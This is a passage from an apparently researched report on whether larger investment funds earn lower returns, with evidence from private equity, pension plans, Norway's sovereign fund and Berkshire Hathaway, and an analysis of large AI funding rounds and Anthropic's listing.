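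Jakab measured how much competition each fund faced by adding up the sizes of all other funds, weighted by how closely their holdings matched its own. A $10 billion rival with a similarity of 0.8 counts as $8 billion of competition, and one with a similarity of 0.1 counts as $1 billion. Among funds that had no part in the scandal, those whose closest competitors lost the most money performed better afterwards than the others, and their managers moved further away from copying an index. He found no difference between the two groups' trends before the scandal.

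This is better evidence of crowding among similar investors than Pástor and colleagues' comparison by style, because similar holdings indicate more directly that two funds want the same assets. But the gain may have been partly temporary. The tainted funds had to sell shares to repay their investors, and rivals could buy those shares cheaply while the selling lasted.

### Gifts to universities

Private equity funds don't take in new money each month, so researchers need a different experiment to study them. In *Does Fund Size Affect Private Equity Performance?*, Bhardwaj, Gupta and colleagues (2025) used donations to private universities. A university that receives a large donation has more to invest, and the researchers found that the managers it already had ties with ended up with more capital.

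Bhardwaj and colleagues estimated how a fund's size affects its returns by using differences in size that have nothing to do with the manager's skill. For example, suppose two equally good managers are each raising a $500 million fund, and a university that invests with one of them receives a large gift and commits an extra $25 million. That manager's fund is now 5% larger. They estimated that a 1% larger fund has a net IRR (the yearly return to investors after fees) 0.1 percentage points lower, so the manager with the extra $25 million would be expected to return about half a point less a year.

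An ordinary comparison of the same kind of funds would miss this. According to the summary in the Institute for Private Capital's *IPC Current Issues in Alternatives Symposium* (2025), fund size has little relationship to returns on average. Managers' skill probably hides how much size reduces returns. Financial Investigator's *EDHEC* (2025), an article on research by the French business school EDHEC, makes a similar point about the very largest funds, which are often run by managers who have succeeded several times before.

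If both findings are right, the manager of a fund twice as large as another would have to be skilled enough to earn about seven points more a year than the other manager with the same amount of money. Such a large difference in skill suggests that the 0.1-point figure either holds only for small changes in size or is too high.

The experiment also depends on gifts having no other connection with returns. Donors may give more when share prices are high, and private funds raised in boom years tend to do worse whatever their size, so a fair test has to compare funds raised at about the same time. Even then, the result applies most directly to managers with university clients, who may differ from other managers.

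### Why larger deals did worse

Bhardwaj and colleagues attribute the lower returns to deal size. Managers with more money bought larger companies, and those purchases performed worse. Financial Investigator points out that the industry's fees encourage this.

Large deals produce fewer spectacular successes. Braun, Dorau and colleagues (2022), in *Size, returns and performance persistence*, an earlier version of their study of buyout funds, found "far fewer home-runs" among larger deals, while larger funds had less risk of doing very badly relative to the market. A hypothetical example shows how this can lower the average:

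| Ten equal investments | Best one | Middle group | Worst group | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small companies | 10 times the cost | Five return 2 times | Four return half | 2.2 times |
| Large companies | 4 times the cost | Seven return 2 times | Two return the cost | 2.0 times |

The large companies never lose money, and the typical investment doubles in both portfolios. The small companies still earn more in total because one of them returns ten times its cost. Brown and colleagues found the same pattern across whole funds.

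In the university-gift study, the larger funds' lower returns did not come with lower risk, partly because the managers used more debt in the additional deals. Debt magnifies losses. If a company's value falls by 20%, an owner who borrowed half the purchase price loses 40% of the money they put in, while one who borrowed 70% loses two-thirds.

### From a 1% change to a doubling

The estimate from the gifts describes a 1% change in size. To apply it to a larger change, one can assume that every further 1% costs the same 0.1 points. This makes the relation logarithmic:

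change in net IRR = −0.1 × ln(new size/old size)/ln(1.01)

Doubling a fund's size takes about 70 successive increases of 1%. At about 0.1 percentage points per increase, a doubling would lower the net IRR by about seven points. That is several times the 0.7 to 1.6 points that studies of buyout funds found after separating the effect of size from past luck.

A seven-point drop in return would often reduce profit in dollars as well. Suppose a $1 billion fund returns 15% a year, or $150 million. If another $10 million lowers its return to 14.9%, the fund earns about $150.5 million. The new money adds only $0.5 million, a return of about 5%. (For simplicity, this assumes that all of the fund's money is invested for the whole year.) If clients could have earned 10% on the new money elsewhere, they are about $0.5 million worse off in total. If each 1% of growth lowers the fund's return by 0.1 points,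 growth increases clients' combined gain over the alternative only if the fund is beating that alternative by more than about ten points a year.

The formula gives implausible results for very large funds. If a fund grew from $1 billion to $100 billion, its annual return would fall by 46 percentage points, so a manager who had earned 20% a year would lose 26%. The manager could avoid this by buying shares in a few very large companies, or even government bonds. A gift to a university that invests in a fund is unlikely to multiply the fund's size, so the experiment can't measure the effect of a hundredfold increase.

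Growth may not reduce returns at a constant rate over smaller changes either. Research reported in Institutional Investor's *The Truth About Private Equity Fund Size* found that funds more than twice as large as their predecessors returned 5.8% less on average. For funds that were 25% to 50% larger, returns hardly changed, although the formula predicts a loss of two to four points. Unlike Rossi's analysis, this comparison doesn't correct for past luck, so the 5.8% figure offers only limited support for the seven-point estimate.

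### Why the experiments disagree

The star ratings changed fund size by only a few percent. Harvey and Liu's estimate implies that a fund that grows by 6% should lose less than 0.02 percentage points of return a year, which is far too little to notice amid the normal variation in fund returns. Mergers can enlarge a fund much more, which makes a loss easier to detect.

The assets differ too. The private equity effect, 0.1 points for each 1%, is outside the range that Reuter and Zitzewitz found for mutual funds as a whole, most of which hold shares or bonds that trade every day. McLemore found that liquidity mattered within mutual funds, so it makes sense that size would reduce returns even more for funds that buy entire companies.

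Stock funds and buyout funds also differ in what managers can do with new money. Reuter and Zitzewitz found that stock funds bought more of the shares they already held and didn't add new companies. That may push prices up a little, but it doesn't require new ideas. A buyout fund that already owns a whole company can't buy more of it, so the manager has to find another deal or choose a larger one.

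The studies also measure returns over different periods. Reuter and Zitzewitz followed funds for up to two years, but the extra money arrived gradually, so the funds were larger for only part of that time. In the first six months, returns were mostly a little higher, possibly because the inflows pushed up the prices of shares the funds already owned. A fund that still holds those shares hasn't yet paid the cost of selling them. A private equity fund's IRR covers the purchase, the years of ownership and the sale, so it reflects more of the return lost to size.

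The star-rating experiment is most relevant to large listed AI companies, whose shares trade heavily enough that an investor can add to existing positions within days. A fund that grows by a few percent and puts the money into such shares should expect little harm to its returns. A fund restricted to AI companies has more reason for caution, because the results for sector funds are uncertain. Smaller listed AI companies are more like the illiquid holdings in McLemore's study. None of the mutual fund experiments resembles the case of an investor with $300 billion to invest.

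Private AI stakes are more like the university-gift case. The investor can't buy whenever it wants and may wait years to sell. A larger pool of money also pushes it towards larger deals, and there are few of those. The match isn't exact, because funding rounds usually sell minority stakes in growing companies, whereas buyout funds take control and borrow much of the price. An AI investor may also be able to invest more in a company it already holds a stake in, but only when the company raises money again, and at the new price.

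The finding about spectacular successes is probably the most relevant to AI. A company worth $1 billion can return ten times an investor's money by growing to $10 billion, if it issues no new shares. A company worth $1 trillion would have to reach $10 trillion, almost twice what Nvidia is worth.

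## What the largest long-term investors report and do

A few pension plans, sovereign funds and companies already manage hundreds of billions of dollars. Their records are more relevant to an investor with $300 billion than the records of ordinary funds, although the sample is small and each investor has its own rules and benchmark. The best evidence that size can help comes from pension plans.

### Why large pension plans do better

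In *Is Bigger Better?*, Dyck and Pomorski (2011) studied 842 defined-benefit plans, which promise workers a set pension, using 1990 to 2008 data from CEM Benchmarking, a firm that collects plans' costs and returns. After costs, the largest fifth of plans, averaging $33 billion each, beat their benchmarks by 0.43 to 0.50 percentage points a year more than the smallest fifth, averaging about $340 million each.

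Past luck distorts this comparison less than it distorts comparisons of investment funds, because a pension plan's size depends mostly on how many workers it covers and how old they are, and members can't move their pensions to a plan with a better record. But plans change size so slowly that Dyck and Pomorski could do little to compare the same plan at different sizes. Only 13 plans grew by about a third or more beyond their investment returns. They did better afterwards, but 13 is too few to prove anything.

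Between a third and a half of the largest plans' advantage came from managing money in-house. They ran 35% of their actively managed assets this way, compared with less than 3% at the smallest plans. Outside managers earned similar returns before costs but were at least three times as expensive. Most of the remaining advantage came from private equity and property, where the largest plans earned about 6 and 4 percentage points a year more, respectively, than the smallest. Dyck and Pomorski found no reliable advantage in listed shares, bonds or hedge funds, so a large investor in listed AI companies shouldn't expect one.

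A second study found the same result for private equity. *Investor Scale and Performance in Private Equity Investments* (Dyck and Pomorski, 2016) attributes up to a third of the gain to lower costs, because large plans avoid some middlemen and invest directly. Better access and longer experience explain only part of the rest. According to Chief Investment Officer, plans with at least $6 billion in private equity returned 10.8% more on it than plans with $27 million or less.

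This seems to conflict with Braun and colleagues' finding that percentage returns fall as private equity firms do larger deals. But a large investor doesn't have to invest through large funds. It can spread its money over many managers, bargain for lower fees and buy stakes in companies alongside the funds, often without a fee. Part of its advantage therefore comes from paying outside managers less. An AI investor can save fees in the same way, but that doesn't increase the number of good AI companies to buy.

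*Scale Economies, Bargaining Power, and Investment Performance* (De Vries, Kalfa and colleagues, 2023) extended the CEM data to 2019. The table compares a plan at the 90th percentile of size with one at the 10th. For each type of asset, size means how much of it the plan holds.

| Type of asset | Extra annual return of the larger plan, after costs |
|---|---|
| Private equity | 4.19 points |
| Property, infrastructure and other real assets | 1.22 points |
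| Hedge funds and mixed funds | 1.09 points |
| Private debt | 0.79 points |
| Listed shares | 0.41 points |
| Whole portfolio | 0.23 points |

The figure for the whole portfolio is low partly because plans keep most of their money in listed shares and bonds.

De Vries and colleagues also measured how costs grow with size. In their formula, a plan's yearly cost in dollars is proportional to *A*^*β*, where *A* is the amount invested, so the cost per dollar changes by a factor of 2^(*β* − 1) each time the amount doubles. They estimate *β* at about 0.75 for index investing, 0.90 for actively managed shares and bonds, and 0.95 on average for private assets and hedge funds. At these values, doubling the amount cuts the cost per dollar by about 16%, 7% and 3%, respectively.

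Savings at these rates are useful but too small to change returns much. Suppose an investor with $300 million pays 0.4% a year for active management of listed shares, a typical fee for outside managers in the data. If the formula held over ten doublings, an investor with $300 billion would pay 0.2%. That saving of 0.2 percentage points is about what Harvey and Liu estimate a mutual fund loses in returns when its size doubles once.

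Large pension funds don't always earn more than small ones. Bikker and Meringa (2024), in *Large pension funds do not invest more effectively than smaller pension funds*, used the Dutch regulator's records of 464 funds. From 2012 to mid-2022, the five largest funds earned 1.50% a quarter and the smallest group earned 1.49%. The five largest did far better in private equity, at 3.58% a quarter compared with 0.46%, and also did better in listed shares. But they earned only 0.33% on bonds, compared with 0.59%, which Bikker and Meringa attribute mainly to poor protection against changes in interest rates. Bonds were about half of the large funds' assets, so the low bond returns cancelled the gains elsewhere.

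The overall evidence still favours large plans. *Investment Performance of Private Pension Plans*, which covers more than 160,000 US plans, also finds that larger ones perform better. Dyck and Pomorski saw no sign that the advantage fades among the biggest plans in their data, several of which had more than $100 billion. But these plans spread their money over many kinds of asset, which an investor who wants only AI can't do.

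### Norway's $2.3 trillion fund

Norway invests its oil and gas income through the Government Pension Fund Global. The fund was worth 22,014 billion kroner on 30 September 2026, according to NRK's *Negativ avkastning for oljefondet i tredje kvartal* (2026). That is more than $2.3 trillion. The fund owns about 1.5% of the world's listed companies on average, according to a Chinese news report, 中财网's *全球最大主权财富基金三季度亏损近300亿美元，继续对大型科技股保持谨慎* (2026).

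Norges Bank Investment Management (NBIM), part of the central bank, runs the fund. The finance ministry sets a benchmark of thousands of companies and bonds and lets NBIM deviate from it only slightly. The results below, before management costs, are from NBIM's *The investments* (2026), except the third-quarter 2026 result, which is from EconoTimes' *Norway’s Sovereign Fund Reports 278 Billion-Kroner Q3 Accounting Loss* (2026).

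| Period | Fund's return | Difference from benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| 1998 to June 2026 | 6.86% a year | +0.24 points a year |
| Ten years to June 2026 | 9.39% a year | +0.24 points a year |
| 2025 | 15.1% | −0.28 points |
| First half of 2026 | 9.4% | +0.22 points |
| Third quarter of 2026 | −0.5% | −0.18 points |

The Norwegian fund's record doesn't show a steady relationship between size and performance. The Ministry of Finance's annual white paper, *The Government Pension Fund 2026* (2026), reports an average excess return of 0.12 percentage points over the past 20 years. Together with the average since 1998, that implies roughly half a point a year in the fund's first eight years, when it was much smaller. The excess return was close to zero in the following decade, as might be expected if growth hurt performance, but it then recovered to 0.24 points while the fund became larger than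 ever.

In a fund this large, small percentage gains become large sums. Two academics commissioned by the ministry estimated that NBIM's management had added just over 600 billion kroner by the end of 2024, or more than 400 billion after costs (about $64 billion and $43 billion at recent exchange rates). But about 97% of the fund's value comes from the money Norway paid in and the return on the benchmark.

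Norway also has a smaller state pension fund, which invests in Norway and other Nordic countries. It was worth 417 billion kroner at the end of 2025, about a fiftieth of the global fund, and has beaten its benchmark by an average of 0.99 percentage points a year since 2007. At the funds' 2025 sizes, 0.99 points would be worth about 4 billion kroner a year to the smaller fund, while 0.12 points would be worth about 25 billion to the global fund. Size may not explain the difference in percentages, because the funds have different managers and markets, and the smaller fund is also a very large investor in its own market.

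### What AI shares did for the fund

Technology shares returned 25.3% in the first half of 2026 and made up 32.2% of the fund's shareholdings at the end of June. If the fund made no large net purchases of these shares, it gained roughly 1 trillion kroner ($110 billion) from them, more than half of its total gain. Some technology companies have little to do with AI, so this is only a rough guide to AI's contribution. In NBIM's *Positive return on the fund's investments* (2026), chief executive Nicolai Tangen gave particular credit to Asian technology stocks.

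Almost all of this came from owning the sector in about the same proportion as the benchmark. NBIM's choices in technology and telecommunications helped its relative return most, but all its decisions about shares together added only 0.23 points. The whole fund beat the benchmark by 45 billion kroner, less than 3% of the half-year's gain.

Returns on the fund's stock holdings varied widely by quarter, from a 2.6% loss in the first to a 16.0% gain in the second. In the third, stocks returned 0.5% and bonds lost 3.5%, according to The Jakarta Post's *Norway sovereign wealth fund loses over $30 billion in 3rd quarter* (2026). In 2025 the fund's stocks had returned 19.3%, although the fund as a whole trailed its benchmark. None of these figures separates AI from the rest of the market.

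NBIM holds less of some large technology companies than its benchmark does. Its deputy chief executive, Trond Grande, told reporters in October 2026 that prices had swung considerably across AI developers, data centres, energy suppliers and chipmakers. He said an accident or a backlash that slowed AI adoption would hurt share prices, though he didn't consider the risk systemic. 中财网 reports that NBIM's cautious adjustment is fairly small because the fund has to stay close to its benchmark.

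A large adjustment would also be hard to carry out. At the end of June the fund held about $560 billion of technology shares, so cutting them by a tenth would mean selling about $56 billion. The ministry writes that for such a large fund "there is nowhere to hide", because spreading investments across countries can't prevent heavy losses when the whole world economy suffers.

### Private companies

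Norway's fund owns almost no private companies. It may buy shares in an unlisted company only if the company's board has said it intends to list, and by 2023 the fund had made only one such investment. In *Investment strategy for the Government Pension Fund Global* (2023), Norges Bank, the country's central bank, asked the finance ministry for general permission to invest in private equity. It argued that the fund misses part of companies' growth because a newly listed company in a developed market typically takes about five years to enter the fund's share benchmark.

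Norges Bank expected its size to help it in private equity. It wrote that the largest investors usually pay private equity managers less than 1.5% a year, compared with 2% for the average investor, and often get better access to the best managers. Across ten other large funds, private equity had returned about 4 percentage points a year more than listed shares over a decade. These arguments rest partly on Dyck and Pomorski's work. Norges Bank also had an interest in making this case, because permission to invest in private equity would have given it more freedom and more staff.

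The proposal was to move 3% to 5% of the fund gradually into private equity, according to The Financial Express. At the fund's current size, 5% is about $117 billion. If that money earned 4 percentage points more than listed shares, the return on the whole fund would rise by 0.2 percentage points, or almost $5 billion a year. That would nearly double NBIM's excess return, but it would be small relative to the fund's total return.

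Parliament had rejected similar requests because of the cost and the difficulty of judging results, and the government declined again in 2024. Cost is a serious objection for a fund that spends 0.038% of its assets a year on management.

Temasek, a Singapore state investor, by contrast holds roughly half its portfolio in unlisted assets, according to its 2025 annual review. The review valued the portfolio at S$434 billion, or about US$324 billion, which is close in size to that of the investor with $300 billion. Temasek was among the investors in the $30 billion that the AI developer Anthropic raised in February 2026, and GIC, another Singapore state fund, co-led that round. Size can bring access to such deals, but if Temasek tripled its money on a $1.5 billion stake, the $3 billion profit would add only 0.9% to its portfolio.

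Temasek's review reported total returns of 7% a year over 20 years and 5% over ten, measured in Singapore dollars. Those figures predate most of its AI investments and depend heavily on its large holdings in Singapore and China, so they are weak evidence of whether direct AI investing works. They show that a large fund can own many private companies without earning exceptional returns overall.

### Berkshire Hathaway's record

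Warren Buffett ran Berkshire Hathaway, which owns whole businesses as well as listed shares, from 1965 to 2025. His warning that huge sums hold back performance can be compared with the company's own results. Berkshire's annual reports list the yearly change in its share price next to the return on the S&P 500 with dividends. Compounding those figures over 20-year periods gives:

| Period | Berkshire, per year | S&P 500, per year | Difference | Berkshire's market value at the end |
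|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1965–1984 | 26.1% | 7.8% | 18.3 points | about $1.5 billion |
| 1985–2004 | 23.6% | 13.2% | 10.4 points | about $135 billion |
| 2005–2024 | 10.8% | 10.4% | 0.4 points | nearly $1 trillion |

Berkshire's excess return fell between the second and third periods in dollars as well as in percentage terms. The company was worth about $24 billion halfway through the second period and $370 billion halfway through the third. Multiplying those values by the differences in the table gives an excess of about $2.5 billion a year in the second period and $1.5 billion in the third. This is a crude version of value added, because it ignores risk and depends on share prices in the first and last years.

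Berkshire paid about $31 billion for a stake in Apple that was worth $161 billion at the end of 2021. Even with this $130 billion gain, Berkshire returned 11.7% a year from 2015 to 2024, while the S&P 500 returned 13.1%.

Factors other than growth may also have contributed to the decline. People study Berkshire because its early results were extraordinary, and some of that was probably luck that couldn't be expected to last. The company also pays tax on its gains, which the index doesn't, and it held $334 billion of cash and short-term government debt at the end of 2024. It may have held that much cash because of its size. In his letter for 2023, Buffett wrote that only a handful of US companies were still large enough to make a real difference to Berkshire, and that "we have no possibility of eye-popping performance".

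Buffett is more credible than most fund managers because he took no fee based on assets. He still had a reason to set low expectations, since they are easier to meet.

### Investors who turn money away

Renaissance Technologies, a hedge fund firm that trades by mathematical rules, has limited its Medallion fund to roughly $10 billion. Gregory Zuckerman's book *The Man Who Solved the Market* (2019) puts Medallion's average return from 1988 to 2018 at 66% a year before fees and 39% after. Renaissance stopped accepting new outside investors in 1993 and later bought out most of the existing ones, so the fund now belongs mainly to the firm's staff. The firm pays out profits to keep the fund from growing.

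If the owners of a $10 billion fund had left their profits in and kept earning 39% a year, they would have had about $270 billion after ten years. They know the strategy better than anyone and would have kept the gains, so their decision to take the profits out is strong evidence that the strategy couldn't earn such returns on much more money. Their decision is little help in estimating how quickly returns would have fallen.

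Renaissance also runs funds for outsiders. When it launched the best known of them in 2005, it said the strategy could handle as much as $100 billion. In 2020 that fund lost about 19% while Medallion gained 76%. A single year proves little, but Renaissance needed a different strategy to invest much larger sums, and that strategy didn't match Medallion's returns.

The venture capital firm CRV gave up a smaller sum in 2024, when it decided to return $275 million of a $500 million fund meant for more mature start-ups because it thought their prices were too high for the likely payoff. At a typical 2% fee, that meant forgoing about $5.5 million a year in fees. Start-up prices depend on how much money all investors bring, so CRV's decision is better evidence of crowding than of harm from its own size. The decision may have been a mistake, since the valuations of leading AI companies rose sharply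 over the next two years.

Actions like these deserve more weight than the fundraising claims of managers whose fees depend on the assets they manage. But the examples may not be representative, because only successful investors can turn money away. A firm may also do so partly to protect its reputation before raising its next fund.

### A modest benchmark and an exceptional return

A pension plan can beat a modest benchmark by paying less for the same investments, and a large plan can do that better than a small one. An investor with $300 billion that gains 0.4 percentage points a year this way earns an extra $1.2 billion annually. It doesn't need the companies it owns to perform better or to find investments that others have missed.

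An investor with $300 billion would need to earn an extra $30 billion every year to beat the benchmark by 10 points. Medallion, one of the most successful funds ever, would make about $6.6 billion a year before fees if it earned its average return on $10 billion, which would be only 2.2 points on $300 billion. At its current size, Norway's fund earns nearly as much, about $5.6 billion a year, by beating its benchmark by 0.24 points.

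## Financing records: how few AI deals can take a billion dollars or more

To beat its benchmark by a wide margin, an investor with $300 billion needs large stakes in companies that can still grow many times over. In AI, most such companies are private or were until recently. The smallest position that matters to this investor is $1.5 billion, and few private companies raise that much from all their investors combined.

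### How many rounds are large enough

No single count covers rounds of every size, so the table combines several. The US figures come from the *Q3 2025 PitchBook-NVCA Venture Monitor* (2025) and the *Q2 2026 PitchBook-NVCA Venture Monitor* (2026), published by the data company PitchBook and the National Venture Capital Association (NVCA), a trade group. The worldwide figures come from SiliconANGLE (2025), which used the Crunchbase database.

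| Size of round | Number of rounds |
|---|---|
| $100 million or more | More than 100 a quarter in the US in the first nine months of 2025, in all industries |
| $500 million or more | 18 worldwide in the third quarter of 2025, in all industries |
| $1 billion or more | Nine named worldwide in the third quarter of 2025, most of them for AI; seven in the US in the second quarter of 2026, five of them for AI |
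| $10 billion or more | At least six for AI between January 2025 and June 2026 |

Three companies raised the six largest rounds. OpenAI raised $40 billion and $122 billion, Anthropic raised $13 billion, $30 billion and $65 billion, and Elon Musk's xAI raised $20 billion. Another xAI round in 2025 may also belong in this group. KPMG's *Venture Pulse Q3 2025* (2025) puts it at $10 billion, but Crunchbase puts it at $5.3 billion.

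The six rounds total $290 billion, about half of what US AI companies raised from venture investors in those 18 months. According to the *Q4 2025 PitchBook-NVCA Venture Monitor* (2026), half of all US venture money in 2025 went into 0.05% of the deals, or about eight out of 16,000. S&P Global found that rounds of $1 billion or more took 41% of AI funding in 2024, 55% in 2025 and 86% in the first quarter of 2026.

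In the first half of 2026, US AI companies raised $355.9 billion in 3,258 deals. OpenAI and Anthropic announced $217 billion of that, which leaves about $139 billion for all other companies. At that pace, an investor who took a tenth of each remaining deal would invest about $28 billion a year. Investing $300 billion would take almost 11 years and require joining more than 6,000 deals a year.

### OpenAI's $122 billion round

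In March 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced "$122 billion in committed capital" at a valuation of $852 billion, including the new money. Committed capital isn't the same as cash, and most of it came from three companies:

| Investor | Amount | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $50 billion | $15 billion at closing and $35 billion later, on conditions |
| Nvidia | $30 billion | Also sells OpenAI most of its chips |
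| SoftBank | $30 billion | Also one of the round's lead investors |
| Individuals, through banks | Over $3 billion | |
| 25 other named investors | Under $9 billion | |

The 25 others in this round, the largest private funding round on record, include Microsoft, BlackRock, Fidelity and Temasek. Most of the big institutions got only a small position. If the 25 were the only other investors, they put in less than $360 million each on average, which is about 0.1% of Temasek's portfolio.

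Amazon's remaining $35 billion depended on OpenAI either listing its shares or reaching certain milestones (Calcbench, *Amazon Offers Glimpse Into AI Investments*, 2026). If OpenAI listed first, Amazon would still pay the price set in the March round, according to the company filing reproduced by Boardroom Alpha. These terms favoured Amazon, because OpenAI was more likely to meet its milestones if it was doing well and its shares were already worth more. *Amazon finishes paying out its $50B OpenAI investment* (Drecksler, 2026) reports that Amazon had paid the full amount by about the end of July, although OpenAI hadn't listed. Amazon didn't say which milestones OpenAI had met.

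About two-thirds of the round came from companies that sell computing to OpenAI. Amazon says OpenAI committed to use about two gigawatts of capacity running on Amazon's own chips. A supplier can accept a lower return on its shares than an investor such as a sovereign fund can, because the supplier also profits from what the AI company buys. Suppose a chipmaker invests $10 billion in an AI company, which spends it all on the chipmaker's chips that it wouldn't otherwise have bought. If half of the chipmaker's revenue is profit, it makes $5 billion on the sale and breaks even if the shares lose half their value.

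### Anthropic's $65 billion round

Anthropic raised its $65 billion in May 2026 at a valuation of $965 billion. The total included $15 billion that hyperscalers had already promised, $5 billion of it from Amazon, so only $50 billion was new money. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) named 27 financial investors and three makers of memory chips. An equal split of the $50 billion among these 30 would have given each about $1.7 billion, just above the smallest useful position for the investor with $300 billion. The lead investors probably took more, and most of the others less.

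The announcement also described agreements for up to ten gigawatts of computing capacity from Amazon, Google and the chip designer Broadcom, but didn't make the investment conditional on them. PitchBook's *The S-1 Expected to Price AI* (2026) points out that Amazon and Google were Anthropic's largest shareholders as well as its most important business partners. If either company pulled back, Anthropic could lose revenue as well as funding.

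Having the money often isn't enough to get into such rounds. Craig and Watson report that sought-after companies restrict special-purpose vehicles, which pool money from many investors to buy one stake. A large investor can invest directly but must still persuade the company to sell it a large share of the round.

### What Anthropic's listing offered a large buyer

In November 2026 Anthropic sold 980 million shares to the public at $83 each, for $81.3 billion. The banks running the sale then used an option to buy another 147 million shares, which brought the total to $93.5 billion, according to Anthropic (2026). Seven chip and cloud companies bought another $26 billion of shares at the same price in a private sale. Nvidia bought about $10 billion of that.

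The $81.3 billion was about one-twentieth of Anthropic's $1.5 trillion valuation, which counts shares the company may still issue to staff and others. The enlarged offering equaled 8.4% of the 13.4 billion shares that already existed.

Investors placed nearly $500 billion of orders for the $81 billion of shares, according to Ehsan (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO Drew Nearly $500 Billion in Orders*. These orders are weak evidence that the market could have absorbed far more, because they weren't binding. Kedrosky (2026), in *Anthropic and the IPO Oversubscription Myth*, explains that institutions routinely ask for more than they want because they expect to get only a fraction, as he did when he ordered the entire Facebook offering.

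If the banks had filled every order in proportion, an investor who wanted $20 billion and ordered exactly that amount would have received about $3.3 billion. Instead, the banks told investors that Anthropic would put existing backers first and that some buyers would get less than they expected, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic’s IPO is about six times oversubscribed, say sources* (2026). The seven suppliers avoided this competition, so their business ties gave them an advantage that cash alone would not have.

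An investor who didn't get enough shares had to buy more on the market, where the price opened at $111.50. It closed at $97.17 that day and at $88.30 the next, 21% below the opening price.

Lock-ups, agreements that stop early holders from selling for a set period, keep most of the company's shares off the market at first. The release dates in the table come from the company's prospectus, as reported in MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026). At $88.30 a share, a $30 billion position is about 340 million shares, or 2.5% of the company.

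| Date | Shares that could trade | Fraction of the company | $30 billion position as a share of the float |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 November, offering only | 1.13 billion | 8.4% | 30% |
| 19 November, with staff shares free to sell | 1.44 billion | 11% | 24% |
| 15 December | 1.75 billion | 13% | 19% |
| 2 February | 2.75 billion | 21% | 12% |
| Soon after the 2026 results | 4.45 billion | 33% | 8% |

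Buying the shares gradually is therefore much easier than buying them all at once. At Bouchaud's ratio of company value to trading, about $6 billion of Anthropic shares would trade each day. A buyer who limited purchases to a tenth of that would need about 50 trading days to invest $30 billion, and the number of shares available to trade would more than double over that period. Daily volume could be lower while that number is still so small.

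The buyer also competes with index funds, which must buy a company when it joins their index. J.P. Morgan, in the second-quarter PitchBook and NVCA report, says that recent rule changes let newly listed companies join sooner. If index funds bought a fifth of Anthropic's initial float while another investor bought $30 billion of shares, together they would need half the shares sold in the offering. Many indexes weight a company by its float, so when lock-ups end and the float grows, the funds tracking those indexes have to buy more shares and absorb some of the new supply.

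### Early and late money in the same company

Sound Ventures, a venture firm co-founded by the actor Ashton Kutcher, invested $35 million in Anthropic in 2023, when the company was worth about $4.6 billion, according to Huxiu's *好莱坞第一VC* (2026). It invested more in later rounds, bringing its total to about $435 million. That stake was worth about $7 billion when Anthropic listed, according to John's *Sound Ventures turned $435 million into a $7 billion Anthropic stake* (2026). This was about 16 times what the firm had invested overall, and the multiple on the first $35 million must have been much higher.

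Larger sums went in later and at higher prices. The table values each round at the $83 offer price.

| Round | Amount raised | Valuation | Value at $83 per dollar invested | Investors' total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | $3.5 billion | $61.5 billion | $15 | $49 billion |
| Third quarter of 2025 | $13 billion | $183 billion | $6.50 | $71 billion |
| February 2026 | $30 billion | $380 billion | $3.40 | $72 billion |
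| May 2026 | $65 billion | $965 billion | $1.40 | $28 billion |

The $15 figure is from Faisal (2026), *How Three Investors Turned Early Anthropic Bets Into a 15x IPO Windfall*, which relays reporting by TechCrunch. The others are estimates made by multiplying together the rises in valuation between rounds, excluding the new money each time. For example, the company was valued at $380 billion after the February round and $900 billion before May's new money, 2.4 times as much. The same method gives $18 for the March 2025 round, rather than the reported $15, so the estimates are probably a little high, partly because they ignore shares issued to staff. They also assume everyone in a round paid the headline price.

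The return on each dollar fell from round to round, but the total profit per round rose until February 2026, then dropped by more than half in May. Later investors had also held their shares for less time. Money from each of the first three rounds grew at a rate of roughly five times a year, so investing in February 2026 instead of March 2025 reduced the gain per dollar but hardly changed the annual rate. Only the May round was clearly slower, at about double a year, which would still be an extraordinary return if it lasted.

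A very large investor couldn't simply have bought more in March 2025, because that round raised only $3.5 billion. If the investor with $300 billion had taken a tenth of the round, it would have gained $4.9 billion, or 1.6% of its pool. An investor with $300 million who put in $15 million would have gained $210 million, or 70% of its pool.

### What a $10 billion venture fund needs

A $10 billion fund that wants to triple its money has to bring in $30 billion. If it owns 10% of each company when it sells, those companies must be worth $300 billion in total:

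total value of companies at exit = fund size × target multiple / ownership at exit

If the manager takes 20% of the profit, a $10 billion fund must bring in $35 billion for its clients to triple their money. If the fund owns 10% of its companies when it sells, they must be worth $350 billion in total. It also has to buy more than 10% at the start, because later funding rounds shrink its share. According to PitchBook and NVCA, US venture-backed companies that went public or were acquired between 2016 and 2025 were worth an average of about $262 billion a year in total. The companies in this one fund would therefore have to be worth more than all US venture-backed exits in an average year.

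The investment firm JSV used similar arithmetic to argue that the largest venture firms were unlikely to earn high returns. It noted that no US venture-backed company had yet listed or sold for more than $100 billion. SpaceX has since listed at $1.7 trillion and Anthropic at more than $1 trillion, but JSV's doubt that enough such exits will happen to support many very large funds still applies.

Funds have kept growing anyway. Sixteen US venture funds of $1 billion or more raised $49.5 billion in the first half of 2026, compared with $27.5 billion for 13 funds in all of 2025. Andreessen Horowitz, Founders Fund and Thrive Capital together raised $34.8 billion, or 48% of all new venture money. Funds of $500 million or more held 58.7% of the industry's unspent money, up from 39.9% a decade earlier, according to PitchBook's *AI, Megadeals, and the Making of a Concentrated Venture Market* (2025).

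To triple that $34.8 billion with 10% stakes in different companies, the three firms would need companies worth more than $1 trillion combined. If each firm owned 10% of the same companies, about $430 billion would be enough, but all three would then depend on the same few successes.

### Overlapping holdings

Twelve of the 24 financial investors that OpenAI named alongside SoftBank also appear in Anthropic's May announcement. They include Sequoia, Coatue, Fidelity, Temasek and the Abu Dhabi investor MGX. Sound Ventures has also held stakes in both companies, owning 0.5% of Anthropic and about 0.15% of OpenAI, according to Giella (2026), in *Ashton Kutcher’s Anthropic Investment Pushes Him Toward Billionaire Status*.

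An adviser quoted by S&P Global warned that an institution that intends to put 10% of its money into something could end up with 15% or 20% in it through several managers. Another investor in the same article argued that this concentration may still be good for returns, because the leading companies are the most likely to list or attract a buyer. Owning both leading AI developers reduces an investor's losses if one loses to the other, but gives little protection if demand for AI falls short.

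Craig and Watson expect large private AI holdings to behave more like an index of the biggest companies, with less chance of beating the market. An institution that holds such an index through several managers pays high fees for a return close to the benchmark.

### Does staying private longer create more room?

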